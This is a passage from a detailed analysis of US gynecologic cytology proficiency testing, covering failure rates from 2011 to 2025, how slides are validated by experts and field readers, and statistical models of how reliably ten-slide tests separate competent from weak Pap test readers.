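| 2011 | 322 of 11,874 (2.7%) | 143 of 5,736 (2.5%) | 146 of 5,768 (2.5%) | 33 of 370 (8.9%) |
| 2012 | 272 of 10,510 (2.6%) | 127 of 4,987 (2.5%) | 114 of 5,219 (2.2%) | 31 of 304 (10.2%) |
| 2013 | 292 of 11,248 (2.6%) | 129 of 5,312 (2.4%) | 124 of 5,577 (2.2%) | 39 of 359 (10.9%) |
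| 2014 | 305 of 11,004 (2.8%) | 146 of 5,098 (2.9%) | 123 of 5,543 (2.2%) | 36 of 363 (9.9%) |
| 2015 | 239 of 10,740 (2.2%) | 111 of 4,912 (2.3%) | 90 of 5,457 (1.6%) | 38 of 371 (10.2%) |
| 2016 | 279 of 10,487 (2.7%) | 114 of 4,768 (2.4%) | 133 of 5,397 (2.5%) | 32 of 322 (9.9%) |
| 2017 | 282 of 11,023 (2.6%) | 120 of 4,861 (2.5%) | 130 of 5,765 (2.3%) | 32 of 397 (8.1%) |
| 2018 | 243 of 10,137 (2.4%) | 106 of 4,573 (2.3%) | 101 of 5,250 (1.9%) | 36 of 314 (11.5%) |
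| 2019 | 245 of 9,846 (2.5%) | 110 of 4,430 (2.5%) | 113 of 5,119 (2.2%) | 22 of 297 (7.4%) |
| 2020 | 210 of 9,543 (2.2%) | 82 of 4,254 (1.9%) | 99 of 5,022 (2.0%) | 29 of 267 (10.9%) |
| 2021 | 230 of 9,274 (2.5%) | 100 of 4,162 (2.4%) | 101 of 4,865 (2.1%) | 29 of 247 (11.7%) |
| 2022 | 210 of 9,060 (2.3%) | 87 of 4,078 (2.1%) | 109 of 4,762 (2.3%) | 14 of 220 (6.4%) |
| 2023 | 204 of 8,869 (2.3%) | 97 of 4,048 (2.4%) | 86 of 4,608 (1.9%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
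| 2024 | 8,716 tested (about 2%) | about 2% | about 2% | about 8% |
| 2025 | 290 of 8,535 (3.4%) | 118 of 3,939 (3.0%) | 143 of 4,413 (3.2%) | 29 of 183 (15.8%) |

The percentages are calculated from the counts because some of CMS's published percentages are wrong. For 2015, CMS lists a 90% pass rate for pathologists with a cytotechnologist, but 5,367 of 5,457 is 98%.

The failure rate in 2025 was the highest since 2007. That year 290 people failed, compared with about 196 if the rate had stayed at its 2023 level. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the results were independent, but they are not fully independent, because many people read the same slides and one poor slide can cause several of them to fail. The rate for primary-screening pathologists was the highest since 2006, but this group is now so small that its rate varies widely, and it ranged from about 6%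 to 12% over the previous ten years.

### Why did the failure rate fall?

In 2008, CMS presented the early results to CLIAC as progress, describing improvements for everyone who reads Pap tests, according to MLO's *CLIAC sets two-year meeting plan*. But pass rates can also rise because the slides get better, readers learn how to take the test, or weak readers leave.

Departures after a failure explain little of the drop in the failure rate from 2005 to 2006. Even if all 104 people who never passed a retest in 2005 had stopped reading Pap tests, and all of them would have failed again, their leaving would have lowered the rate only from 9.2% to 8.4%. The actual rate in 2006 was 5.4%. For primary-screening pathologists, the same calculation gives 24%, compared with an actual rate of 17%. Some people may have passed a retest and then left, which can't be seen in yearly totals. But about 500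 people certain to fail would have had to leave to produce the whole drop, and the number of people tested fell by only 259.

The failure rate also seems to have fallen during 2005, before anyone faced a second year of national testing. By 26 August, 12% of the people tested had failed (650 of 5,274). Subtracting these from the final totals gives a failure rate of 7% for people tested later (527 of 7,557). The rate fell in all three groups.

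Better slides may have contributed to the fall in the failure rate. Bonfiglio told CLIAC that the Midwest Institute checked its slides against the examinees' own answers, withdrew those that performed badly, and changed failures on them to passes. If some of the 650 early failures later became passes, the rate for late 2005 was higher than 7% and the fall was smaller than it looks. People who took the test later also had more time to hear what it was like.

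Failure rates may also depend on who chooses to take the test early. CMS's *Cytology Update* (2006) reports that 27 of the first 249 primary-screening pathologists tested in 2006 failed, or 11%. The final totals imply that 51 of the remaining 201 failed, or 25%. Perhaps people who expected to do badly put the test off.

Field-validated slides can't fully explain the fall in failure rates, because CAP used them from the start and its failure rate still fell in all three groups over the program's first four years. CAP kept removing slides that performed badly, though, so its test may have become fairer during that time. Davey, Goodrich and colleagues later reported a significant drop in appeals, and they credit field validation with producing slides that readers regard as fair.

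The remaining possibility is that readers got better, either at reading slides or at taking the test. Pass rates alone can't show which. A large gain in skill is unlikely because failure rates fell quickly, most of these people had already read Pap tests for years, and few had to take remedial training. The comparison by Hughes and colleagues also found a shift towards caution, which can raise a reader's score without making the reader better at telling normal cells from abnormal ones. But it covered only 2006, so it can't explain later years. To separate skill from familiarity with the test, researchers would need to follow the same readers on comparable slides for several years, both in the test and in a setting without penalties.

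### The decline of primary-screening pathologists

Between 2005 and 2025, the number of primary-screening pathologists who took the test fell by 61%, from 468 to 183. The number of test takers also fell by 40% among cytotechnologists and by 24% among pathologists who work with a cytotechnologist. Crothers, Blond and Chmara think testing has discouraged primary-screening pathologists from reading Pap tests. Davey and colleagues agree that some pathologists stopped because they had trouble passing, but say others stopped because they no longer saw enough slides. Newer guidelines call for less frequent screening and more HPV testing, which has reduced the work for all three groups.

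Pathologists also came under professional pressure in April 2006, when the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories leave primary screening to cytotechnologists except in emergencies. A pathologist who followed this advice and began working with a cytotechnologist would move to another column of the table while still reading Pap tests.

The test does not seem to be mainly driving out the weakest members of this group, because that should have kept lowering the failure rate among those who stayed. The rate fell steeply until 2007, when the group was still almost as large as in 2005. Between 2008 and 2023 the group shrank by half, from 442 to 213, but its failure rate stayed at about 10%.

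## How is the right answer to a slide established?

Before a slide can count in the test, at least three pathologists must agree unanimously on its category. If they call it a lesion or a cancer, a biopsy must confirm the finding. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cytology; gynecologic examinations* lets a testing programme do this either by comparing the slide with the biopsy result already on file or by having a certified pathologist examine the tissue again. Negative and unsatisfactory slides need only the pathologists' agreement.

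In 1990 the government proposed a panel of at least five pathologists, with 80% agreement on both the slide and the biopsy. The final rule of 1992 requires only three pathologists, but they must agree unanimously. It doesn't specify whether the three must work independently, or whether they may see marks someone else has made on the slide. The American Society for Cytotechnology later asked for a blind review of unmarked slides. In 2009 CMS encouraged blind review but didn't propose to make it mandatory. It did propose that the three pathologists should routinely read Pap tests, which the existing rule doesn't require.

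### What a biopsy can confirm

A biopsy is a small piece of tissue that a clinician removes from the cervix for a pathologist to examine. If the tissue contains severe precancerous change, the patient had a high-grade lesion, regardless of how anyone reads her slide. But the brush may have missed cells from the lesion, so the biopsy can't show that they reached the slide. The three pathologists have to establish that by examining the slide.

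Biopsies are a poor check on low-grade lesions. *On cytology PT, CAP enlightens CMS* (CAP Today, 2009) reprints an abridged version of CAP's comments to the government, which give three reasons. The HPV infection may clear up before the clinician takes the tissue, the clinician may take it from the wrong spot, and pathologists often disagree about mild changes in tissue. According to CAP, pathologists agree more often about low-grade Pap slides than about low-grade biopsies, but their agreement on the slides is limited too. Birdsong and colleagues note that in the large trial of women with equivocal or low-grade results, expert reviewers upheld only 69% of the original low-grade readings.

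The biopsy requirement makes programmes discard some good low-grade slides because the tissue taken weeks later doesn't show the lesion seen in the cells. In 2006, CLIAC recommended that the government drop the requirement for low-grade slides and keep it for high-grade ones. CAP wanted to drop it for both, arguing that field validation, in which many ordinary readers assess each slide, ultimately determines the reference answer. CLIAC's position is better because, for a high-grade slide, the biopsy is the only evidence that doesn't come from people looking at the same cells. Without it, a mistake that most readers share could become the official answer.

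### Why three experts are too few

Birdsong and colleagues' main scientific objection in 2006 was that three experts can agree about a slide that many competent readers would place in another category. There is plenty of evidence that experts disagree. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes a Polish audit of slides that laboratories had read before the women were diagnosed with invasive cancer. The organisers mixed in other slides from ordinary screening so that the experts couldn't guess which were which. Pairs of experts gave the same answer on 51% to 64% of the audited slides and 37% to 62% of the others. A testing programme would pick clear examples, which this audit did not do, so agreement on test slides should be higher.

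Slides with the same reference answer can also differ greatly in difficulty. Birdsong and colleagues cite a 1994 workshop in which Valente and Schantz gave proficiency tests to practising readers. The reference answer for three of the slides was "low-grade". On two of them, 92% and 94% of readers agreed, but on the third only 67% did.

A difference of this size can decide who passes. Suppose a reader has a 95% chance of being right on each of the other nine slides, and each mistake loses 10 points, so that one mistake is allowed. This reader fails about 9% of the time if the tenth slide is the 94% one, and about 17% of the time if it is the 67% one. A panel of three that agrees on both slides can't tell them apart.

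### How field validation works

CAP had been trying out slides on ordinary readers since 1989 in an educational programme, long before it ran an official test. Birdsong and colleagues and Crothers and colleagues describe the procedure, which has five steps:

1. A laboratory donates a slide with its diagnosis. If the diagnosis is a lesion or cancer, the laboratory must already have a biopsy that confirms it.
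2. Three pathologists and a cytotechnologist from CAP's cytopathology committee check the diagnosis.
3. CAP circulates the slide in its educational programme and collects at least 20 responses.
4. CAP calculates how many of the responses fall in the right broad group. The groups are unsatisfactory, negative (including infections and repair) and abnormal. At least 90% must be right, and the standard error of that percentage must be no more than 0.05.
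5. CAP's staff remove slides with cracks, chips, air bubbles or faded stain. The others can go into the test.

The standard error measures how far the percentage might be off because only a limited number of people have read the slide. For a share p of correct responses among n readers, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). If 18 of 20 readers are right, p is 0.90 and the standard error is 0.067, so the slide doesn't qualify yet. If 19 of 20 are right, the standard error is 0.049 and the slide qualifies. A slide that stays at 90% needs at least 36 responses to qualify.

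The next table shows how much stricter this is than a panel of three. It assumes that the experts are no better than other readers at giving the reference answer, that everyone reads independently, and that CAP decides after exactly 20 responses.

| Share of all readers who would give the reference answer | Chance that three experts all give it | Chance that at least 19 of 20 readers give it |
|---|---|---|
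| 95% | 86% | 74% |
| 90% | 73% | 39% |
| 80% | 51% | 7% |
| 70% | 34% | 1% |

A slide that three in ten readers would get wrong has a one in three chance of passing expert review but almost no chance of passing field validation. The real panel is probably more lenient than the table suggests, because in the CAP programme that Birdsong and colleagues describe, the experts knew the donating laboratory's diagnosis when they reviewed the slide. Khalbuss, Pantanowitz and Parwani (2011), in *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology*, note that knowing the original diagnosis affects what a reviewer detects. The ordinary readers in field validation don't know the diagnosis.

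The 90% criterion puts low-grade and high-grade lesions in the same group, so readers would count as agreeing even if half of them called a slide low-grade and the other half called it high-grade. CAP therefore added requirements for the exact category. For high-grade slides, at least 70% of responses had to be "high-grade" or cancer, according to *The potential for failure in gynecologic regulatory proficiency testing* (2006). This still allows slides that more than a quarter of readers call "low-grade". The validation is therefore less strict about separating low-grade from high-grade, the one distinction on which only pathologists can lose points.

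### How many expert-approved slides fail?

*Measuring the significance of field validation in the College of American Pathologists* (Renshaw, Wang and colleagues, 2005) covers more than 10,000 slides that CAP's experts had approved between 1989 and 2004. Field validation rejected 19% of the conventional slides and 15% of those made with ThinPrep, a brand of liquid-based preparation. The table gives the published rates by reference answer. The rates for ThinPrep slides with low-grade and high-grade lesions come from Birdsong and colleagues.

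| Reference answer | Conventional slides rejected | ThinPrep slides rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfactory | 51.7% | 54.5% |
| Negative: repair | 58% | 76.9% |
| Negative: herpes | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Negative: *Trichomonas* (a parasite) | 11.7% | not given |
| Negative: *Candida* (a yeast) | not given | 8.4% |
| Low-grade lesion | 31.8% | 15.8% |
| High-grade lesion | 9% | 17.6% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 4.5% | not given |
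| Adenocarcinoma | not given | 5.1% |

The law requires an unsatisfactory slide in every box, but these slides are hard to validate. A programme that uses field validation has to find about two that experts have approved for each one it can keep. In Valente and Schantz's workshop, only about 60% of readers recognised unsatisfactory slides. Readers disagree partly because "too few cells" and "hidden by blood" are matters of degree, so they have to agree on a cut-off as well as on what they see.

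Nearly a third of the conventional low-grade slides failed, although three experts had agreed on each diagnosis and a biopsy had confirmed it. The rate is high partly because these slides had to meet the extra requirement for the exact category. High-grade slides failed less often, but they matter more because a test-taker who misses one fails automatically. More than one in six ThinPrep slides that met the legal minimum did not meet CAP's.

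The rejection of a slide in field validation shows only that too many readers gave a different answer from the experts, not that the experts were wrong. The slide may show a real lesion in only a few cells, lie close to the border between two categories, or be poorly stained. Field validation can't distinguish between these causes.

### What unvalidated slides do to the results

CAP estimated how field validation of slides affects failures, using responses from more than 15,000 people in its educational programme between January 2004 and April 2005. *The potential for failure in gynecologic regulatory proficiency testing* compares high-grade slides that had passed field validation with others that met only the legal minimum. Readers called 5.3% of the unvalidated conventional slides negative, compared with 1.2% of the validated ones. For liquid-based slides, the rates were 4.0% and 2.2%.

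Each of these answers would have meant automatic failure on the official test. With one high-grade slide in each box, using validated slides would prevent about three-quarters of the automatic failures on conventional slides and almost half of those on liquid-based ones. Pathologists missed unvalidated slides more often than cytotechnologists, but the two groups did equally well on validated ones. The study suggests that pathologists may have been at a disadvantage because nobody had screened the slides for them.

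Birdsong and colleagues criticised the slides in the first national test because only three pathologists had reviewed them. The test's rate of automatic failures was more than three times the rate at which readers missed high-grade slides in CAP's own test over the next two years, which is roughly the difference expected from CAP's estimate. The comparison is loose because the first rate is per test and the second is per slide, so having several high-grade slides in a box would explain some of the gap.

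A study by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which CMS cites in its 2009 proposal, shows that field validation can also catch problems with how the material looks to the reader. In Maryland, 52 pathologists and 59 cytotechnologists took the state's usual test on glass slides and a second test on a computer. The computer images were copies of glass slides that Maryland had validated over 11 years of testing, but nobody had validated the images. Four of the images fell below 90% agreement. Since the reference answers for the original slides were well established, the images were probably at fault. When the researchers left those four out, scores on the two tests were similar, which is not surprising because they had removed the images on which readers did worst.

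### Does validation make the test too easy?

An obvious objection is that 90% of readers may not agree on a real patient's slide. If a programme removes every slide that many readers get wrong, fewer readers will fail, but only because the test has become easier. The miss rate was lower on validated slides partly because CAP had chosen them for having few misses.

The reply correctly describes which slides are removed. Crothers and colleagues acknowledge that only the best examples in each category reach the test and that this appears to bias the results. Repair, the change in cells as damaged tissue heals, is the harmless condition that readers most often mistake for a high-grade lesion. In the test, they called 5.4% of repair slides high-grade, compared with 1.4% of ordinary negative slides. But repair accounted for only 0.4% of responses to negative slides in the official test from 2006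 to 2011, down from 4.7% in the educational programme before 2006. Inflammation of the thinned tissue that is common after menopause fell from 982 responses in the earlier programme to 5 in the test. Women with these conditions still have Pap tests, and they are sent for a colposcopy if a reader mistakes the condition for a lesion.

Some difficult slides also come from women with cancer. *Cytologic Features of Squamous Cell Carcinoma* compares 8 cancer slides on which readers in CAP's programme did poorly with 17 on which they did extremely well. All 25 had the same reference answer. Slides with very few abnormal cells are also likely to be left out of the test, and these made up most of the false negatives in the comparison that Macios and Nowakowski reviewed. Without them, the test is a weaker measure of a reader's ability to find abnormal cells, the step at which many of the serious errors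 in daily work arise.

Slides that competent readers disagree about would be unfair in the current test. The pass mark is 90 and missing one high-grade lesion means automatic failure, so a high-grade slide that 20% of competent readers call negative would fail those readers. A programme could include hard slides only if it used more of them and gave each one less weight. Under the current rules, validated slides are the better choice. A pass shows that the reader can recognise clear examples of each category, but it is much weaker evidence of how the reader would do on slides that cause disagreement.

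CAP could also choose its slides in a way that keeps more of the useful hard ones. Suppose 15% of readers are weak. A slide that all the good readers get right and all the weak ones get wrong would be ideal for a test, but it would fail field validation because only 85% of readers agree on it. A slide that a random 5% of readers miss would pass, even though missing it is unrelated to skill. The overall percentage doesn't distinguish a useful hard slide from an ambiguous one, so a programme would also have to check whether the people who miss a slide do badly on other slides.

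### Unequal slides within a category

Field validation narrows the differences in difficulty but doesn't remove them. *Robustness of validation criteria in the College of American Pathologists* (Renshaw, Walsh and colleagues, 2006) examined 16,948 slides and found that those with herpes, *Trichomonas*, squamous cell carcinoma or adenocarcinoma met the criteria much more securely than unsatisfactory slides, ordinary negative slides, and low-grade and high-grade lesions.

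The test's four categories mix easier and harder kinds of slide. A programme can meet the requirement for a category D slide with a cancer, which readers seldom miss, or with a high-grade lesion, which is harder. For category B it can choose herpes or an ordinary negative slide. One box can therefore be clearly easier than another even when both satisfy the regulation and contain only validated slides. Birdsong and colleagues recommended that every box have a similar mix of the easier and harder kinds. They also wanted slides of the same category to meet the same standard, so that one high-grade slide with 75% agreement wouldn't appear beside another with 90%.

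A slide can also become harder when the reader's job depends on the answer. *PT performance of HSV, Candida challenges* (Schwartz, 2009) reports that slides with herpes and *Candida* were among the easiest to validate, but that readers did worse on them once official testing began. Crothers and colleagues found that readers called 0.6% of herpes slides high-grade before official testing and 0.9% during it. Cells in the early stages of a herpes infection can look like those of a high-grade lesion, so cautious readers may have chosen high-grade as the safer answer. CAP validates its slides where mistakes have no consequences, so validation can't fully predict answers on the test.

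### Slides that wear out

A slide that passes field validation can still deteriorate. Stains fade, glass breaks or gets scratched, and the thin cover over the cells can come loose. CLIAC noted that liquid-based slides fade faster than conventional ones. Khalbuss and colleagues point out that laboratories can usually cut another section from a block of tissue, but can't make a second copy of a Pap slide. Validation adds to the wear, because at least 20 people have to handle the slide before it can enter the test.

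Renshaw, Mody and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring the significance of participant evaluation of acceptability of cases*, asked readers in CAP's educational programme whether each slide was in acceptable condition. Of 17,210 readings, 2.9% included a complaint. Complaints were slightly more common for validated slides than for the others (3.3% against 2.6%), perhaps because the validated ones had been in circulation longer. Readers put validated slides in the wrong broad group 10.4% of the time when they found the slide unacceptable, compared with 1.8% when they found it acceptable.

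Damage probably explains some of this sixfold difference, but a reader who is struggling with a slide may also be quicker to blame its condition. Crothers and colleagues later concluded that fading had not caused the false alarms in their data, because their results were the same whether or not they accounted for repeated readings of the same slide. This is weak evidence, since they didn't compare each slide's early readings with its later ones.

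Birdsong and colleagues wanted programmes to monitor every slide continuously and withdraw any that fell below the validation criteria. They also thought that if this happened during a round of testing, anyone who failed because of the slide should not be penalised or charged for a retest. Digital slides would solve the problem of wear, because everyone would see the same unchanging image, but the regulation still specifies glass slides.

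### What the two programmes do now

CAP still uses both stages. According to its *PAP PT Appeal Process and Submission*, three board-certified pathologists accept each slide, and pathologists and cytotechnologists in the educational programme then validate it. CAP removes a slide from the test if a referee in an appeal disagrees with the reference answer. Davey and colleagues report that the stock of slides is smaller than when the programme began.

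ASCP says its programme tests basic locator and diagnostic skills, follows the federal rules, and draws on its experts' knowledge and on experience from more than 40,000 individual tests.

Field validation remains voluntary, because CMS withdrew the 2009 proposal that would have required it. CMS must approve each programme, and under the regulation, boxes should be comparable between programmes as well as within them. But the regulation sets no measure of difficulty for checking whether the CAP and ASCP tests are equally hard.

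## How much can ten slides show about a reader?

Even if every reference answer were correct and every slide equally hard, ten slides would still be a small sample of a reader's work, so a good reader will sometimes get two wrong and a poor one will sometimes get nine right. Nagy and Collins calculated in 1991 how often each would happen. O'Leary reproduces their results in *Proficiency Testing in Cytopathology*, a set of lecture slides from the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology.

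### Luck on a single test

Nagy and Collins used a binomial model, in which each answer is either right or wrong, the reader has the same probability p of being right on every slide, and the answers are independent. With ten slides and a pass mark of 90, the reader can make at most one mistake. The chance of making none is p¹⁰. The chance of making exactly one is 10p⁹(1 − p), because the mistake can fall on any of the ten slides. For a reader who is right on 80% of slides, these chances are 0.107 and 0.268, so the chance of passing is about 38%.

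The table gives the chance of passing tests of different lengths, always with 90% needed.

| Share of slides the reader gets right | 10 slides | 20 slides | 40 slides | 60 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 92% | 95% | 97% |
| 90% | 74% | 68% | 63% | 61% |
| 80% | 38% | 21% | 8% | 3% |
| 70% | 15% | 4% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

Lengthening the test from ten slides to 20 makes little difference to the 95% reader, who fails 9% of the time on the shorter test and 8% on the longer one. But it nearly halves the 80% reader's chance of passing. CAP used these two readers as examples in its 2009 comments to the government. According to CAP Today, CAP accepted that the effect on the 80% reader might be a reason to lengthen the test, although it opposed the test as a whole.

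A reader who is right 90% of the time fails more often as the test gets longer. Their true ability is exactly at the pass mark, so no number of slides can put them clearly on one side of it. CMS relied on Nagy and Collins to claim that a 20-slide test would not substantially change a competent reader's chance of failing, and it took "competent" to mean right 90% of the time. On that definition, competent readers would fail 26% of ten-slide tests and 32% of 20-slide tests. The claim is much more accurate for readers who are right 95% of the time.

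One remedy would be to set the pass mark below the level that counts as competent. The American Society for Cytotechnology suggested a pass mark of 80. On ten slides, the 90% reader would then pass 93% of the time, but the 80% reader would pass 68% of the time. CMS preferred to keep 90, arguing that few people were failing.

Nagy and Newton (2007) argue in *Review of Penner's criteria for proficiency testing in cytopathology* that reliability should be one of the basic requirements for such a test. A ten-slide test is unreliable for readers near the pass mark. If the 90% reader took two tests, they would pass one and fail the other 39% of the time.

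### What the model leaves out

The real test's scoring grids give partial credit for some mistakes and subtract points for one, and Wiseman's results for 2005 show the effect on failure rates. Cytotechnologists put 92% of their slides in the right category. If they had all been equally good and every mistake had lost them ten points, they would have failed about 20% of their tests, but they failed only 7%. The same model predicts 11% for pathologists working with a cytotechnologist, who actually failed 10%, and 28% for primary-screening pathologists, who actually failed 33%. The model is closer for pathologists because they receive less partial credit and because the automatic failure for a missed high-grade slide raises their failure rate.

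Slides also differ in difficulty, even within one category. Suppose 40% of all slides are hard, and a reader gets every easy slide and half of the hard ones right. This reader is right 80% of the time, but passes 75% of the time if the box has two hard slides, 31% if it has four, and 11% if it has six. A longer test reduces this problem too, because the share of hard slides varies less among large boxes than among small ones.

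In 2009, CMS said for similar reasons that it was "not possible to calculate actual statistical power" for a test of either ten slides or 20. Power here means the test's ability to tell competent readers from incompetent ones. It depends on who takes the test, which slides are in the box and how the grid weights each mistake. CMS said it lacked the performance data and asked the public to suggest methods.

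Researchers at the CDC had already tried to compare ten-slide and 20-slide tests using real results. They simulated a 20-slide test with raw data from Maryland's tests between 1998 and 2004, but told CLIAC that this was not a true comparison and that the results were inconclusive. So the government based its proposal to double the number of slides only on the binomial model. The model showed that 20 slides are better than ten at catching weak readers, but not how many weak readers either test would catch in practice.

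### What retests do

A reader who fails is retested on another ten slides within 45 days. The 80% reader has a 0.624 probability of failing one test and a 0.624², or 0.39, probability of failing both, so this reader passes by the second test 61% of the time. (O'Leary's presentation gives 85%, which doesn't follow from the model.) The next table also shows the chance of failing a third test, which has 20 slides. A reader who fails that test must stop reading Pap tests.

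| Share of slides the reader gets right | Passes at least one of two ten-slide tests | Fails all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 0.06% |
| 90% | 93% | 2% |
| 80% | 61% | 31% |
| 70% | 28% | 70% |

The second chance rescues nearly all of the good readers who were unlucky, but it also lets through many of the weak ones.

Testing every year has the opposite effect. An 80% reader who never improves and takes every retest has an 84% chance of failing three times in a single year at least once over five years. For the 95% reader, the chance is about 0.3%. Yearly testing with retests can therefore separate these two readers fairly well, but it takes years, and the weak reader is examining patients' slides in the meantime. Good readers also sometimes fail. Over ten years, the 95% reader has a 59% chance of failing a year's first test at least once.

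Readers in a British programme in the West Thames region also had two hours for ten slides, and a single miss meant failure. *Evaluation of Proficiency Testing as a Method of Assessing Competence* (1997) reports that they passed 96.4% of 971 tests. It also describes seven readers who passed six rounds and then missed an abnormal slide on the seventh. This is about what one should expect, since someone with a 3.6% chance of failing each round has a 23% chance of failing at least one in seven. According to O'Leary, three other readers performed poorly in repeated rounds and chose to retire.

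In the United States, people who failed the first test did about as well on the second as everyone else had done on the first. Under the binomial model, this would be surprising if a minority of persistently weak readers had caused many of the failures. Suppose 2% of readers were right on 80% of the slides and the other 98% were right on 97.5%. About 3.7% of all readers would fail the first test, which is close to the actual rate in 2007. But the weak readers would make up a third of those who failed, and 23% of the retests would also end in failure. *Final 2007 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results* reports that only 4% of retests did (19 of 434). Counting everyone who skipped the retest as a failure would raise that rate to only 8%.

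Either fewer than 2% of readers were that weak on the test's slides, or failing made them prepare much better. In both cases, most first-test failures in 2007 look like bad luck or a passing lapse. The primary-screening pathologists of 2005, by contrast, failed 33% of first tests and 34% of second tests, which is what would happen if each of them read about 88% of the slides correctly. That suggests the group was weaker overall, rather than containing a few very bad readers, though some of the weakest may have dropped out before the retest.

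### What a pass leaves open

A reader with an error rate of 26% would get all ten slides right about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ = 0.049). By the usual 95% standard, then, a perfect score rules out only error rates above about 26%. A reader who passes with nine out of ten could have an error rate of up to 39%. A perfect score on 20 slides would lower the limit to 14%, and a reader would have to get 59 slides right in a row to bring it below 5%.

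CAP told CMS that measuring competence properly takes at least 100 slides, to achieve a 90% confidence interval. It didn't say how wide the interval should be, and the number of slides means little without that. If a reader got 90 of 100 slides right, the 90% interval would extend about five percentage points on either side of that score.

These limits describe what one person's score can prove by itself. An employer also knows that most trained readers are good, and should combine the score with that knowledge. Suppose 10% of readers are right on 80% of slides and the rest are right on 95%. After someone passes the first test, the chance that they are a weak reader falls from 10% to 4%. If the employer knows only that they passed on the first or second attempt, it falls to 6%. After someone fails the first test, the chance rises from 10% to 45%, so the reader is still more likely to be good.

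CAP made a similar argument against the automatic failure. It wrote that because a 95% reader has a 9% chance of failing, a single mistake is more likely to come from a competent reader than from an incompetent one. CAP was probably right, given how few people fail and how many of them pass the retest, but the 9% alone doesn't establish this. The answer also depends on how many readers are incompetent. With these two kinds of reader, most failures come from competent readers only if fewer than about 12% of all readers are incompetent.

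### One high-grade slide

The error that matters most for patients is calling a high-grade lesion negative, and a box may contain only one high-grade slide. A reader who misses half of all high-grade lesions will get that slide right half the time. By the same 95% standard, one correct answer rules out only miss rates above 95%, and two correct answers rule out only those above 78%. Showing that a reader misses fewer than 5% of high-grade lesions would take 59 high-grade slides without a miss, or 59 years of testing at one such slide a year.

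The automatic failure gives this slide more weight in the score but doesn't make it more informative. Suppose 95% of readers miss 1% of high-grade slides, about the rate in CAP's test in 2006 and 2007, and the other 5% miss 10%. With one such slide in each box, only about a third of the automatic failures would come from the weaker group, and nine out of ten of the weaker readers would get the slide right.

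In 2009 CMS proposed, and later withdrew, a reform that would have given readers a 20-slide test every two years. Each test would have included at least two high-grade slides, and a reader could have missed one of those and still passed. CMS wanted to judge readers' ability to recognize high-grade slides on more than one example.

The proposed test would have protected good readers but caught very few bad ones. A reader who misses 20% of high-grade slides has a 36% chance of at least one automatic failure over two yearly tests with one such slide each. On the proposed test, which has two such slides, this reader has a 4% chance of missing both. For a reader who misses 1% of high-grade slides, the corresponding chances are 2% and 0.01%. Neither version has enough high-grade slides to be both fair to good readers and likely to catch bad ones.

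### New York's case for longer tests

New York State had been testing readers on glass slides since 1968, and in June 2006 it sent two speakers to CLIAC. One was Nagy, by then head of pathology at the state's laboratory. He told the committee that a ten-slide test cannot reliably tell competent readers from incompetent ones, and that passing an incompetent reader is a more serious mistake than failing a competent one. The competent reader will probably pass the second time, but the incompetent one goes on reading patients' slides until the next test.

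Nagy proposed a test of 40 to 60 slides when a person enters practice, followed by another every five to ten years. Many professional boards recertify at such intervals, and he argued that the ability to read slides doesn't fade. There was some evidence for this in New York, where the failure rate had not risen after the state switched from testing every year to every two years. In the binomial model, a 60-slide test would pass 97% of readers who are right on 95% of slides and 3% of those who are right on 80%.

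Tests of this length exist elsewhere in cytology. *Implementation of p16/Ki67 dual stain cytology in a Danish routine screening laboratory* describes two technicians who learned a newer staining method in 2019. Their first course ended with a 40-slide exam with a pass mark of 90%, and the manufacturer also recommended comparing their readings with an expert's on 50 patient slides. Testing two people this way is much easier than testing 12,000.

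Several CLIAC members thought tests of 40 to 60 slides would be hard for the programmes to supply and would keep staff away from work too long. Diane Solomon of the National Cancer Institute, who had led the committee's working group, found larger tests appealing in theory, but she said that two 20-slide tests within six years would have the same mathematical effect as one larger test every six to ten years.

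That is true only if someone adds the two scores together. If readers have to pass each test separately, the 95% reader will fail at least one 15% of the time, compared with 5% for a single test of 40 slides. Retests would let most of these readers pass, but they would also give weak readers more chances. CLIAC later recommended 20 slides every three years.

CMS rejected using more than 20 slides because it would "add additional costs and burden with no established benefit". It also noted that a shortage of suitable slides had been the main reason national testing started so late. It estimated that the existing test cost a total of $1.5 million to $5.5 million a year in 2005 dollars, or about $120 to $430 per reader, mostly for lost working time.

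This is a good answer to anyone who wants 60 slides every year or two, but New York had asked for longer tests at much longer intervals. Forty slides every ten years is four a year, and 60 slides every five years is 12 a year, compared with ten a year now. CMS accepted this kind of trade-off in its own proposal, which assumed that using twice as many slides half as often would leave the demand for slides and readers' time roughly unchanged. CMS had no data showing a benefit from longer tests, but it also had no data showing a benefit from 20 slides.

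CMS had a stronger objection to the long intervals. It rejected even CLIAC's three-year cycle because poor readers might go undetected for longer. The 3% in the table applies only to a reader who is already weak on the day of the test. A reader who became careless a year later could work for another four to nine years before the next test.

Adding up each reader's yearly scores would avoid much of this conflict. Six yearly tests contain 60 slides, and CMS has a confidential database for monitoring each person's results. Each year's test is now judged separately, so a reader who scores 90 six years in a row has the same standing as one who scores 100 every time. A running total would show the difference without requiring more slides, and a very bad result in one year could still lead to immediate action.

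### Guessing by elimination

Readers know that every box contains at least one slide from each of the four categories. If they are sure of nine slides and none is high-grade, the tenth must be, and they can answer correctly without putting it under the microscope. CLIAC discussed this in 2006, and the American Society for Cytotechnology complained that the rule might make the test measure mathematical skill instead of diagnostic skill.

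The guarantee also helps when two slides are in doubt. Suppose a pathologist has eight slides right, none of them high-grade, and thinks each of the other two has a 20% chance of being high-grade and is otherwise negative. Without the guarantee, the best strategy is to call one high-grade and the other negative, which passes 80% of the time. With the guarantee, at least one of the two must be high-grade, so the pathologist can call both high-grade, make at most one false alarm, and pass with 90 or 100 points. A cytotechnologist, who loses only five points for a false alarm, can do the same with three doubtful slides.

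This also works for unsatisfactory slides. Suppose three slides are left, each either negative or unsatisfactory, and the reader has not yet found an unsatisfactory one. At least one of the three must be unsatisfactory, and calling a negative slide unsatisfactory loses only five points. A reader who calls all three unsatisfactory will therefore score at least 90 if the other seven answers are right.

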